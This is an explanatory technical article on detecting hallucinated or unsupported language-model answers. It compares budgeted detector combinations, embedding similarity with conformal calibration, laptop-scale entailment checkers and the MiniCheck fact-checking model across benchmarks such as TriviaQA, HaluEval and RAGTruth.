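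The budget enters as a limit on which scores the regression may use. If detector i costs cᵢ and the budget is B, the method looks for the set S that minimises the error on validation data, subject to:

Σ cᵢ ≤ B, summed over the detectors in S

The researchers measured cost in model calls. P(True), its stated-number version, the three contradiction prompts and inverse perplexity (the geometric mean of the token probabilities) need one call each. SelfCheckGPT and two other sampling detectors need one call per sample. A small entailment model that compares the question with the answer needs no calls to a large model. Ten detectors can form 1,023 sets, and the researchers could fit and compare them all in 1.8 seconds on one processor.

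The search happens once, before the system goes into use. Unlike in a cascade, every answer then receives the same checks. If the chosen set uses five calls, 1,000 answers need 5,000 calls, even if P(True) alone would have been enough for most of them. The advantage is that the cost per answer is predictable.

### Results with Mistral-7B

The main experiments used Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as the detector. It also generated the answers to the closed-book questions in TriviaQA. The other datasets supplied the texts to check, which were summaries in HaluEval, claims in FEVER, and answers to 11 varied tasks in BIG-bench. The researchers ran the sampling detectors only on TriviaQA.

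They treated correct answers as the positive class when calculating F1, as Bouchard and Chauhan did. The first row of the table, calculated from the published figures, shows the score a detector would get by giving every answer the more common verdict.

| Detector | TriviaQA F1 | TriviaQA accuracy | HaluEval accuracy | BIG-bench accuracy | FEVER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict for every answer | 0.816 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
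| Inverse perplexity | 0.816 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Entailment model | 0.854 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| P(InputContradict) | 0.815 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| P(True) | 0.826 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 10 samples | 0.861 | 0.80 | – | – | – |
| Best set for 2 calls | 0.831 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Best set for 5 calls | 0.862 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
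| All scores combined | 0.911 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

No single score was best on every dataset. SelfCheckGPT performed best on TriviaQA, P(True) on HaluEval and BIG-bench, and P(InputContradict) on FEVER, where each claim comes with a document that supports or refutes it.

Inverse perplexity was near chance on HaluEval, with an accuracy of 0.506. Mistral-7B had not written the HaluEval summaries, so the score measured only how likely the model would have been to use the same words. Even on Mistral-7B's own TriviaQA answers, inverse perplexity was no more accurate than accepting every answer.

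Combining all the scores helped most on TriviaQA, where the share of wrong verdicts fell from 20% with SelfCheckGPT to 14%. On the other three datasets, accuracy rose by less than 0.02 over the best single score, and F1 on BIG-bench fell from 0.65 to 0.60. TriviaQA was the only dataset where the combination could include sampling, which probably explains much of the difference.

On HaluEval and BIG-bench, the two-call set matched the full combination to four decimal places on every measure. The search probably chose the same small set even without a limit, since a combination that used all seven available scores would be unlikely to match so closely. If so, the remaining detectors added nothing.

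### What the budget bought

On TriviaQA, the best set of detectors for five calls reached an F1 of 0.862, about the same as SelfCheckGPT with ten samples (0.861) but with half the calls. This was still well below the full combination's 0.911. Budgets of two to four calls gave only 0.828 to 0.832, barely more than P(True) alone. The jump at five calls may have come from SelfCheckGPT with five samples, which the smaller budgets could not include.

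A separate test suggests that fewer samples can be enough. Valentin and colleagues varied the number of samples used to check TriviaQA answers from Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from the same company. P(True) plus SelfCheckGPT with two samples, three calls in total, did as well as SelfCheckGPT alone with nine. This is a single result on one question set, but the correlations between the scores make it plausible. On TriviaQA, they found a rank correlation of 0.79 between SelfCheckGPT and another sampling detector, but only 0.42 between SelfCheckGPT and P(True). P(True) therefore adds evidence that further samples mostly would not.

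### Problems with counting calls

The number of calls is only a rough measure of cost, as the researchers acknowledge. A P(True) call generates one token, while a new sample generates a whole answer. Sampling a 300-token answer could therefore cost far more than a P(True) call, although each counts as one call.

Calls to different models also count the same toward the budget. On TriviaQA, one P(True) call to Mixtral reached an accuracy of 0.81, slightly higher than SelfCheckGPT with Mistral-7B and ten samples. A developer might therefore do better with one call to a stronger model than with ten to a weak one. With the weaker OpenLLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B, P(True) did no better on TriviaQA than accepting every answer. Agnimo and colleagues found a similar dependence on the model when they tested self-assessment on the grounded answers in RAGTruth. It reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67 for Llama-2-13B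 but was uninformative for the two smaller models.

The budget formula also adds up the detectors' costs as if each ran alone, although several sampling detectors can share the same samples. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a later benchmark, stores samples in advance for such reuse. It is also unclear how the formula treats the entailment model. Because that model needs no calls, a one-call budget should have allowed it alongside P(True), but on TriviaQA the reported result is for P(True) alone. For precision, Valentin and colleagues advise developers to measure the real cost in their own application.

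### Limits of the experiments

The researchers used 80% of each data set for fitting. For TriviaQA, that was about 14,000 labelled answers, far more than most developers would have for a new product.

The sampling detectors also assume that a question has one correct answer. That assumption fails for the question about Google's founders and for Valentin and colleagues' example of a lunch recipe, where a soup and a salad are both fine. Calibration can't fully fix this, because a low score may come from either an error or a question with several good answers. For such tasks, a developer would have to rely on P(True) and the other checks that examine only one response.

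### Later tests with stronger models

All four models in the Amazon experiments are now old and weak, but later studies have mostly confirmed that combining scores helps, and they suggest that it doesn't require much labelled data. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) combined 19 scores for Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini using only 100 labelled answers. The study measured how much accuracy improves when the system rejects low-scoring answers, with higher values being better. A linear combination of calibrated scores raised the result from 0.78 to 0.82 for Llama on TriviaQA and from 0.69 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on maths problems, but it stayed at 0.77 for GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA.

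The same study did not search for the best subset of 19 scores because there are more than 500,000 combinations. Testing them all would take only about 15 minutes at the speed of the Amazon search. The more serious problem is that, with 100 labelled answers, some combinations would look good by luck.

A learned combination can also work on a data set it was not trained on. Chauhan and colleagues built ensembles that worked well on Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o models. When they trained the ensembles on one data set and tested them on a related one, AUROC fell by at most 0.03, and the ensembles still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 tests. They did not test whether an ensemble trained on one subject or model works on another.

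Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested three GPT-4.1 models and Llama 4 Maverick. They combined sampling scores and the model's stated confidence with a new kind of evidence, whether the model had correctly answered the 20 most similar questions in a labelled set. The combination beat the best single score in 14 of 15 cases, by about 0.03 in AUROC on average. Some of that gain comes from the similar questions, so combining detectors alone would gain less.

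Neither of these 2026 studies repeated the search under a budget, but Mbacke and colleagues also tried leaving out the sampling scores, which saves 20 generations per question. For GPT-4.1, this lowered AUROC from 0.911 to 0.894 on the science questions in SciQ and from 0.782 to 0.667 on the obscure facts in SimpleQA. Because the loss was much larger on SimpleQA, a developer has to test the choice of detectors on the questions the system will face.

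Combining several judges is less promising. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested three ensembles of different language models, and none beat the best single model on any measure. The models tended to make the same mistakes.

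## A test of semantic similarity against source documents

When an answer comes with a source document, the cheapest check is to measure how close the two texts are in meaning. In a December 2025 experiment, this check was set to catch about 95% of unsupported answers. It wrongly flagged 0% of supported answers on one data set and 100% on another. The experiment's author concluded that embeddings cannot detect the plausible errors of modern language models. The results support a narrower conclusion, partly because of how researchers built the data sets.

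### Why a wrong date barely changes the score

An embedding model represents a text as a vector, usually of several hundred numbers. Training adjusts the model so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, which is why cosine similarity can be used as an approximate measure of similarity in meaning.

Suppose the source contains the sentence "The museum opened to the public in 1887." One answer copies it but changes the year to 1889. Another gives the right year in different words: "Visitors first came in 1887." In a toy embedding with only three numbers, which stand roughly for the subject, the event and the date, the vectors might be:

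- source: (0.8, 0.6, 0.1)
- false copy: (0.8, 0.6, −0.1)
- true paraphrase: (0.6, 0.8, 0.1)

Each vector has length √1.01. The cosine with the source is (0.64 + 0.36 − 0.01)/1.01 = 0.98 for the false copy and (0.48 + 0.48 + 0.01)/1.01 = 0.96 for the true paraphrase. The false copy is closer to the source because changing the date alters the vector less than changing the wording does.

Real embeddings can behave in the same way, although they have no separate number for the date. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Inserting "not" left the cosine similarity with the original at 0.98, while two affirmative versions that differed by two words scored only 0.96.

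Years are a particular weakness of this test. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 embedding models averaged 54% on a retrieval test that depended on numerical details, where guessing would score 50%. On four-digit whole numbers, they did no better than guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that for 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers depended more on how they were written than on their size. Such a model would tend to place 1887 near 1889 because they share three digits, and might place 1899 and 1900 further apart.

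### Setting the threshold with conformal calibration

The December experiment used conformal calibration, a method that chooses a threshold with a guaranteed average recall. The developer collects n unsupported answers, gives each a suspicion score (for example, 1 minus the cosine similarity to the source) and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If α is the share of errors the developer is willing to miss, the threshold is the score in position

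k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The detector flags every new answer that scores at least this much.

With 600 unsupported answers and α = 0.05, k is 30. If a new unsupported answer comes from the same distribution as the other 600, its score is equally likely to take any of the 601 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls below the 30th-lowest of the original scores is 30/601, or just under 5%, so the detector catches at least 95% of such answers on average. The guarantee fails if the new answers are of a different kind, and it doesn't limit false alarms, which the developer has to measure separately.

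A few very hard cases can determine the threshold. Suppose 90% of unsupported answers score higher than every supported answer, while the other 10% score lower than every supported answer. The AUROC is 0.90, and a detector could catch 90% of the errors with no false alarms. To catch 95%, it would have to flag every supported answer too. A false positive rate of 100% at 95% recall therefore doesn't prove that a score contains no information.

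### The false alarms

The experiment averaged three heuristic scores with equal weights and used calibration sets of about 300 to 600 examples. Its results were:

| Data set | Source of the unsupported answers | False positive rate at about 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies written by GPT-3 | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Responses written by GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral and others | 88% |
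| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% |

Similarity was only slightly better than chance on RAGTruth, because flagging 95% of all answers at random would give a false positive rate of 95%. The measured false positive rate is based on 65 supported answers and has a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 95%. A larger commercial embedding model from OpenAI did not solve the problem.

On HaluEval, the researcher also tried GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, as a judge. It had a false positive rate of 7%, which the researcher took as proof that the task "is solvable via reasoning". But the researcher prompted the model for a one-word answer and limited its output to ten tokens, so it could not write out any reasoning.

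The comparison with embeddings was also uneven, because the judge caught 67% of the unsupported answers, not 95%. At 67% recall, embeddings still had a false positive rate of about 78%. The judge was clearly better, though it missed a third of the errors. The 78% figure conflicts with the statement in the paper's conclusion that the false positive rate stays above 90% at every threshold.

An entailment ensemble also did better than similarity. After calibration, it had a false positive rate of 57% at 93% recall, compared with 93% for random flagging at the same recall. If 5% of answers were unsupported, about 34% of the judge's flags would be correct, compared with 8% of the ensemble's and 4% of those from similarity at 67% recall. The ensemble would be too noisy to use alone, but its scores were informative, and the entailment models had an AUROC of 0.81.

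The paper nevertheless calls both entailment and embeddings insufficient for this task. It used general entailment models, so its results do not rule out specialised ones such as MiniCheck, a small model trained to match GPT-4's judgements. The paper also claims that the usual order of scores reverses on WikiBio, but this does not match the average scores it reports.

### How HaluEval's false answers came about

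Most of the errors in *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) were written on purpose, so the experiment is wrong to describe them as real hallucinations, in contrast to the swapped answers. Li, Cheng and colleagues made 30,000 of the examples by asking ChatGPT to write false answers, drawing 10,000 each from existing sets of questions, dialogues and news articles. For the questions, they gave ChatGPT a passage, the question and the right answer, and asked for an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect".

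ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question, one from a single long prompt and one after a conversation that gave it the instructions in stages. It then chose the more plausible of the two. In one example from the prompt, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the false one is "U.S. Highway 70".

HaluEval also includes some errors that ChatGPT made without being told to. Human annotators checked 5,000 of its responses to ordinary requests and found unsupported content in 977, or 19.5%. But Li and colleagues chose these requests because ChatGPT's answers to them varied most, so this rate is not typical of ordinary use.

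The 0% and 100% results therefore come from two kinds of artificial error. An answer swapped in from another question is usually about the wrong subject, so it is easy to detect. HaluEval's false answers are about the right subject because ChatGPT was given the passage and the right answer when it wrote them.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a better guide to ordinary errors. It contains 17,790 responses that six models wrote while answering questions from retrieved passages, describing businesses from structured data, or summarising news. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported passages in each response, and a third reviewed cases where the two differed considerably. The annotators found unsupported content in 43.1% of the responses, ranging from about 29% for questions to 69% for business descriptions.

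One response in RAGTruth shows how an ordinary error can stay very close to its source. The source says that 3D ultrasounds are best performed between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and that the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks. The response gave the time as "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". That is the wrong range for the best pictures, but nearly all the words came from the source.

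Response length adds to the problem because a single embedding of the whole response mostly represents its supported parts. RAGTruth responses average about 131 words, and those with unsupported content contain fewer than two unsupported passages on average. Niu and colleagues also counted a true statement as unsupported if the source did not mention it. They marked such statements separately, so a developer who wants to allow them can exclude those labels.

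### When closeness is a sign of error

A 78% false alarm rate at 67% recall is worse than chance, since flagging answers at random would give a 67% false alarm rate at the same recall. Many false answers in HaluEval must have scored as more similar to the source than the true ones.

A June 2026 benchmark supports this explanation. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, tested detectors that run on a laptop processor. They reversed the usual rule and treated higher similarity as a sign of error, because they expected HaluEval's false answers to overlap more with the source than the true ones. Cosine similarity then had an AUROC of 0.736 on questions, 0.656 on dialogue and 0.528 on summaries. The usual rule would have scored 0.264, 0.344 and 0.472, below chance on all three tasks.

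Answer length probably explains part of the reversal. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that unsupported answers in HaluEval tend to be longer than supported ones, and the prompt for questions allowed false answers to have about five more words than the right one. Consider ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order:

ROUGE-L = 2 × (shared sequence length) / (answer length + source length)

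If the source has 60 words and the right answer is a single word found in it, the answer's ROUGE-L score is 2 × 1/61 = 0.03. A false answer of six words, five of which appear in the source in the same order, scores 2 × 5/66 = 0.15. The false answer scores higher only because it contains more words from the source.

This pattern would be a poor rule in practice, because a detector that treats closeness to the source as a sign of error would give its highest error score to an answer that quotes the source exactly.

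Other results on HaluEval vary just as widely. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.941 for plain cosine similarity on the 10,000 questions and attributes it to the distance between false and correct answers. A score that depended on having the correct answer would not help a detector in use, which has none. The paper's own score, a ratio that indicates whether an answer lies closer to the source or to the question, had a mean AUROC of 0.805 across five embedding models. Supported answers averaged 1.18 and unsupported ones 0.91. A ratio may work better than raw similarity here because a longer answer tends to move closer to both texts.

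*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) did better still with a simple classifier trained on HaluEval's labels. The classifier used scores from two off-the-shelf entailment models, text lengths and measures of word overlap. On questions, it caught 97% of the false answers with a precision of 98%, which implies a false positive rate of about 1.6%. The entailment ensemble in the December experiment, with its 57% false alarms, imitated this system. On summaries, HALT-RAG was much weaker, with a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of about 34%.

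Goswami and Kurra removed the length and overlap features only when testing on summaries, where this reduced F1 by 1.3 points. These features may have contributed much more on questions, where true and false answers differ in length. Results on HaluEval alone cannot show how well such a classifier would work on errors that a model makes unprompted.

### Detectors that run on a laptop

Faujdar and Kadvani drew 3,000 examples from each of HaluEval's three generated tasks. They used 1,000 per task to set thresholds and the other 2,000 to test ROUGE-L, cosine similarity, BERTScore, an entailment model with 184 million parameters, and a combination of the four.

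BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual tokens instead of whole texts. These embeddings depend on context, so "bank" has a different vector in "river bank" and "bank account", *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. For an answer with tokens a₁, …, a_m and a source with tokens s₁, …, s_n, BERTScore finds the best match for each token in both directions:

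P = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, sⱼ)

R = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(aᵢ, sⱼ)

BERTScore = 2PR/(P + R)

A single wrong fact lowers the score only slightly, even when the method compares tokens. Suppose seven of the eight words in the museum sentence match perfectly and "1889" has a similarity of only 0.6 to "1887". P is still (7 + 0.6)/8 = 0.95.

The combination adds the entailment and similarity scores with a weight w, chosen on the validation examples:

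score = w × (1 − probability of entailment) + (1 − w) × cosine similarity

The table gives the AUROC on each task and the approximate speed on an Apple M4 laptop. For ROUGE-L, similarity and BERTScore, a higher value again counts as a sign of error.

| Detector | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries | Answers per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.817 | 0.612 | 0.563 | 900 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.528 | 58 |
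| BERTScore | 0.821 | 0.637 | 0.469 | 62 |
| Entailment | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.567 | 3.9 |
| Similarity and entailment | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.574 | 3.7 |

The combination had the highest AUROC on all three tasks, although its lead over entailment on summaries was within the margin of error. Its F1 was 0.792 on questions, 0.694 on dialogue and 0.518 on summaries. BERTScore had a higher F1 on summaries, 0.658, but only because it flagged nearly every summary, catching 99% of the false ones with a precision of 49%.

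Faujdar and Kadvani recommend combining entailment and similarity by default for questions and dialogue. For questions, this is risky outside HaluEval. The best weight for questions was w = 0.4, so 60% of the score came from treating closeness to the source as a sign of unsupported content. The similarity term would make the detector worse on a data set where supported answers are closer to their sources than unsupported ones are. Entailment alone avoids this problem and had an AUROC of 0.795 on questions. For dialogue, w was 0.9, so the combination relied much less on similarity.

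The results on summaries were poor because the entailment model read only the first 800 characters of each article, while the median article had 3,458. Increasing the limit to 1,600 characters raised AUROC from 0.567 to 0.629. At 3,200 characters, AUROC fell to 0.577 because many inputs exceeded the model's configured maximum of 512 tokens.

Splitting both texts raised AUROC to 0.683. Faujdar and Kadvani divided each article into chunks of 800 characters and each summary into sentences, then checked every sentence against every chunk. They kept the highest entailment probability for each sentence, reasoning that one supporting chunk is enough, and averaged these values over the summary. Scoring each summary by its least supported sentence instead gave a lower AUROC of 0.633, perhaps because one mistaken low score can then determine the score of the whole summary.

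At the measured speeds, checking 1,000 answers would take about one second with ROUGE-L, 17 seconds with cosine similarity and just over four minutes with entailment. Checking summaries in chunks needs about 20 times as many entailment checks, so 1,000 summaries would take nearly an hour and a half. A laptop could do that overnight, but a user waiting for a single summary would wait about five seconds longer.

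### Where similarity is still useful

Similarity makes little sense as a filter in front of a cheap judge. In the December experiment, GPT-4o mini cost about $0.10 per thousand checks. Suppose a developer sent this judge only the answers flagged by similarity, with the rates from RAGTruth and 5% of answers unsupported. The filter would flag 88% of all answers, so it would save about one cent per thousand answers and miss 5% of the errors. The saving would be larger with a more expensive judge, but it would still be only 12% of the cost of judging every answer.

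Similarity is more useful for catching answers about the wrong subject. Its perfect result on swapped answers suggests that it could detect when a system pairs one user's question with another user's answer, provided the two are about different subjects. It would be much less reliable if both users had asked about nearly identical contracts, because the wrong answer would resemble the right source.

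Embeddings can also be used to choose which passages to check with the entailment model. In the chunk method, an article with ten chunks and a summary with six sentences require 60 entailment checks, which take about 15 seconds on the laptop. Embedding the 16 pieces of text takes a fraction of a second. Checking each sentence against only the two closest chunks would then require 12 checks and take about three seconds. Faujdar and Kadvani did not try this shortcut. The embeddings would only have to match a sentence about the museum's opening to a passage on the same subject, because the entailment model would check the date. But if the supporting passage isn't among the two closest chunks, the detector may flag a sentence that the article supports.

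## MiniCheck, a small entailment model trained to match GPT-4

The entailment models in the December experiment were trained on general-purpose examples and raised too many false alarms to be useful alone. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained an entailment model specifically to check claims against documents. The 770-million-parameter model scored within a percentage point of GPT-4 on human-labelled claims, at about 1/400 of the cost.

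### How an entailment classifier compares two texts

An embedding model turns the source and the claim into vectors separately, so much of the detail is gone before the comparison takes place. An entailment classifier processes both texts together, as one sequence of tokens. Each layer of the network updates every token's representation using the other tokens, so "1889" in a claim can interact directly with "1887" in the source. The last layer gives each label a raw score z, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

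p(label) = e^z(label) / Σ e^z, summed over all labels

If the raw scores are 3.0 for "implies", 0.5 for "neutral" and −1.0 for "contradicts", the probabilities are 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

Tang and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradicts" into a single label, "unsupported", because contradictions were rare in their test data. A developer therefore can't tell from MiniCheck's score whether a claim contradicts the source or adds to it. The main version is built on Flan-T5, a text-generating model from Google. The score is the probability the model gives to the answer "1", and a claim counts as supported if the score is above 0.5.

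General entailment datasets mostly pair a short passage with a single statement, while real sources can run to thousands of words. Many classifiers accept only about 512 tokens, so developers split the source. AlignScore, the best small checker before MiniCheck, has 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), those examples came from seven language tasks, and AlignScore splits long texts into chunks of about 350 tokens. Faujdar and Kadvani later used the same chunk method. Averaging the sentence scores can hide an error. If three sentences score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, the whole text scores 0.67 and passes a threshold of 0.5.

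Splitting also fails when the evidence for one sentence lies in two chunks. Even within a chunk, a general classifier may miss an error in a sentence that contains several facts. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a summary states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems to be beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the source, the person who disagrees accepts this about weather and disputes it only for labour problems. The source supports three of the four facts in the sentence, and the classifier has to combine remarks by two speakers to detect that the fourth is wrong.

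### Making training data from a claim

Human-labelled errors were scarce and most existing datasets were meant for testing, so Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 create training examples in two ways. One method, "claim to document", started with about 400 claims from Wikipedia. Suppose one was "The museum opened in 1887 and charged no entry fee."

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, which are statements too small to divide further. Here they are "The museum opened in 1887" and "The museum charged no entry fee".
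2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the date, these could be "The museum opened three years after the town hall" and "The town hall opened in 1884". For the fee, they could be "The museum charged the same as the library" and "The library was free to enter".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all four sentences in its own words, without stating the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
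4. GPT-4 writes more documents, each with one of the four sentences left out. Without the town hall's opening year, for example, a document no longer supports the museum's date.
5. The researchers pair each document with the whole claim and with smaller claims made from some of its facts.

A claim with n facts produces 2ⁿ − 1 such combinations, so the museum claim produces three:

| Document | Whole claim | Date only | Free entry only |
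|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Town hall's year missing | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |
| Library's fee missing | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |

The same claim has different labels for nearly identical documents, so a classifier can't learn the labels from the claim's wording or its similarity to the document, and has to check each fact.

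GPT-4 also checked the results. In step 4, 53% of the new documents still supported the claim, and the researchers discarded them. GPT-4 is more accurate when it compares a fact with a few sentences instead of a whole document, and these checks used only a few sentences. This helps explain how a much smaller model could come so close to GPT-4, since many of its training labels came from easier comparisons than the ones it had to make.

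### Making training data from a document

Artificial documents may differ from real ones, so the "document to claim" method started with about 300 news articles. The researchers divided each article into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarised each chunk in a sentence. For the first chunk of an article about the museum, it might write "The museum opened in 1887 and charged no entry fee." The researchers assumed that these summaries were correct, because language models rarely make mistakes with such short texts.

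They split the summary into facts and build smaller claims as before. Then they delete one sentence at a time from the chunk, and GPT-4 judges whether the rest still supports each fact. For example, if only the deleted sentence gave the year, the date becomes unsupported, but free entry is still supported. A claim with several facts is labeled "supported" only if GPT-4 judges that every fact is supported.

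Finally, the researchers pair the same claims with the article's other two chunks. One chunk might mention the museum's 1987 centenary, which supports the opening date in different words.

GPT-4's mistakes can end up in the labels. Three of the researchers checked 40 examples from each method and agreed on the correct label for each. The automatic labels were correct for 80% of the claim-to-document examples and 78% of the document-to-claim examples. The researchers' individual labels were correct 85% and 88% of the time on average, respectively.

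The final training set had about 7,000 examples from each method and 21,000 from ANLI, an existing dataset that people wrote to fool entailment models. When the researchers left out the 14,000 synthetic examples, balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9%. It was 71.5% with only the claim-to-document examples added back and 72.7% with only the document-to-claim examples. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 to write supporting and non-supporting texts instead of following the detailed procedure, the resulting models did much worse on claims that required combining sentences.

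### The rule that one supporting document is enough

A search step often returns several documents for one sentence. MiniCheck scores the sentence against each document separately and keeps the highest score:

support(c) = max over j of M(Dⱼ, c)

Here M(Dⱼ, c) is the score for document Dⱼ and claim c. A sentence therefore counts as supported if any one document supports all of it.

Suppose a local history gives the museum's opening year and an old guidebook says that entry was free. Neither document supports the whole claim, so they might score 0.30 and 0.25. MiniCheck takes the maximum, 0.30, and flags the sentence even though the two documents together support it. A developer could avoid this by joining the documents into one input, but Tang and colleagues did not find that necessary on their test data. The same problem can arise within a single long document, because MiniCheck splits long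 documents into chunks of about 500 words.

The rule can also be too lenient. If one web page gives 1887 and a more reliable one gives 1889, a claim with either date passes. Checking more documents increases the chance of wrongly accepting a claim. If the classifier has a 5% chance of accepting an unsupported claim for each document, and its mistakes are independent, the claim has a 23% chance of passing when checked against five documents (1 − 0.95⁵).

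### Results in 2024

To test MiniCheck, Tang and colleagues combined ten human-labelled datasets into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. It covers summaries of news, interviews and council meetings; answers from chatbots and search engines; and claims from Wikipedia. They left out HaluEval because ChatGPT had written that dataset's errors on request. The test set has 12,949 claims, and the main result is the average balanced accuracy across the ten datasets.

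| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the whole test | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 | $8.26 |
| MiniCheck (770M) | 74.7% | $0.24 | $0.019 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 | $12.74 |
| MiniCheck (355M, built on AlignScore) | 72.7% | $0.20 | $0.015 |
| AlignScore (355M) | 70.4% | $0.20 | $0.015 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6% | $4.75 | $0.37 |
| Flan-T5 (770M), trained only on ANLI | 61.4% | $0.24 | $0.019 |

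The last row shows that MiniCheck's advantage did not come from its size. When trained on 163,000 ANLI examples instead, the same Flan-T5 model was 13 points less accurate than MiniCheck, which used 35,000 examples in total. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters was no more accurate, at 61.0%.

The averages for GPT-4 and MiniCheck don't show how their results varied by dataset. MiniCheck was ahead by 7 points on search engine answers, while GPT-4 was ahead by 8 on Wikipedia claims. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, both scored only about 59%.

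Matching GPT-4 also meant only fairly modest accuracy. If a checker catches 74.7% of unsupported claims and accepts 74.7% of supported ones, and 5% of claims are unsupported, only about 13% of the claims it flags are actually unsupported. Some of MiniCheck's apparent mistakes on the benchmark were errors in the benchmark's labels, but it also raised false alarms in use. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of AI-written résumé summaries, examined 50 sentences that MiniCheck had given low scores and found that most were paraphrases of the résumé. The study therefore treats the number of flags as an upper limit on unsupported content.

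### What the 400-fold saving depends on

GPT-4's cost of $107 is about 446 times MiniCheck's $0.24. Tang and colleagues ran MiniCheck on their own graphics card and converted the running time at $0.80 an hour, the price of renting the same card, so $0.24 pays for 18 minutes. The calculation assumes that the card is always busy. A developer who rents it all day pays $19.20 regardless of the number of claims. At GPT-4's price then, $19.20 would have paid for about 2,300 checks, so GPT-4 would have been cheaper for a developer with fewer claims than that per day.

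GPT-4's cost also included processing the document again for every claim. When several sentences share a source, a single call can check them all, which reduced GPT-4's cost on the interview and meeting summaries from $16.70 to $6.72 with almost no change in accuracy. Combining checks helps less when each sentence has its own search results.

The cost ratio also depends on which large model is used for comparison. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported the cost of about 1,200 checks. Their own checker, which has 8 billion parameters and writes an explanation for each verdict, cost $0.10, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2 and $0.80 for DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning. GPT-5.2 therefore cost about 150 times as much as the small checker, and DeepSeek-V3.2 cost 8 times as much.

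Since 2026, developers have been able to get similar savings without renting a graphics card. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested decision models, which are hosted models that return only a choice between given labels and a probability for each. On 2,675 RAGTruth responses, Jev and Perplexity Decider matched the balanced accuracy of the general-purpose model gpt-6-sol, at about 82.6%. Checking a thousand responses cost $0.08 with Jev and $0.03 with Perplexity Decider, compared with $4.10 with gpt-6-sol.

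But their errors were very different. Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the unsupported responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the supported ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. If 5% of responses were unsupported, about 53% of Perplexity Decider's flags would be correct, compared with 15% of gpt-6-sol's.

### Splitting claims into atomic facts

Many fact-checking systems split each sentence into atomic facts and check them one by one, so even a short text can require many checks. In an example from Tang and colleagues, biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 atomic facts, and comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. At the benchmark's average costs, those checks would cost $1.07 to $1.69 with GPT-4, or less than half a cent with MiniCheck.

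To test whether splitting claims into individual facts was worth the cost, the MiniCheck paper split the benchmark's claims and counted each claim as supported only if all its facts were. Most claims had two to four facts, so checking them took two to four times as much time and money. GPT-4's total cost rose from $107 to $212, while its balanced accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. AlignScore gained 1.1 points, but the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck lost 1.4.

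Splitting a claim into facts can hurt accuracy, partly because every fact has to pass. If a checker accepts each supported fact 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a fully supported claim with four facts only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

Si and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and again found little benefit from splitting, which changed the average score of ten checkers by between −0.2 and +0.5 points.

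Rewriting sentences to make sense on their own did not help either. A sentence such as "It opened in 1887" is unclear without the one before it, so Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in the missing context. This raised the cost of checking with GPT-4 to $161 without improving its accuracy, and lowered MiniCheck's by 0.6 points. The documents in the benchmark were already about the right subject, so the checkers could usually infer what "it" meant. A search engine would have more trouble finding evidence for such a sentence.

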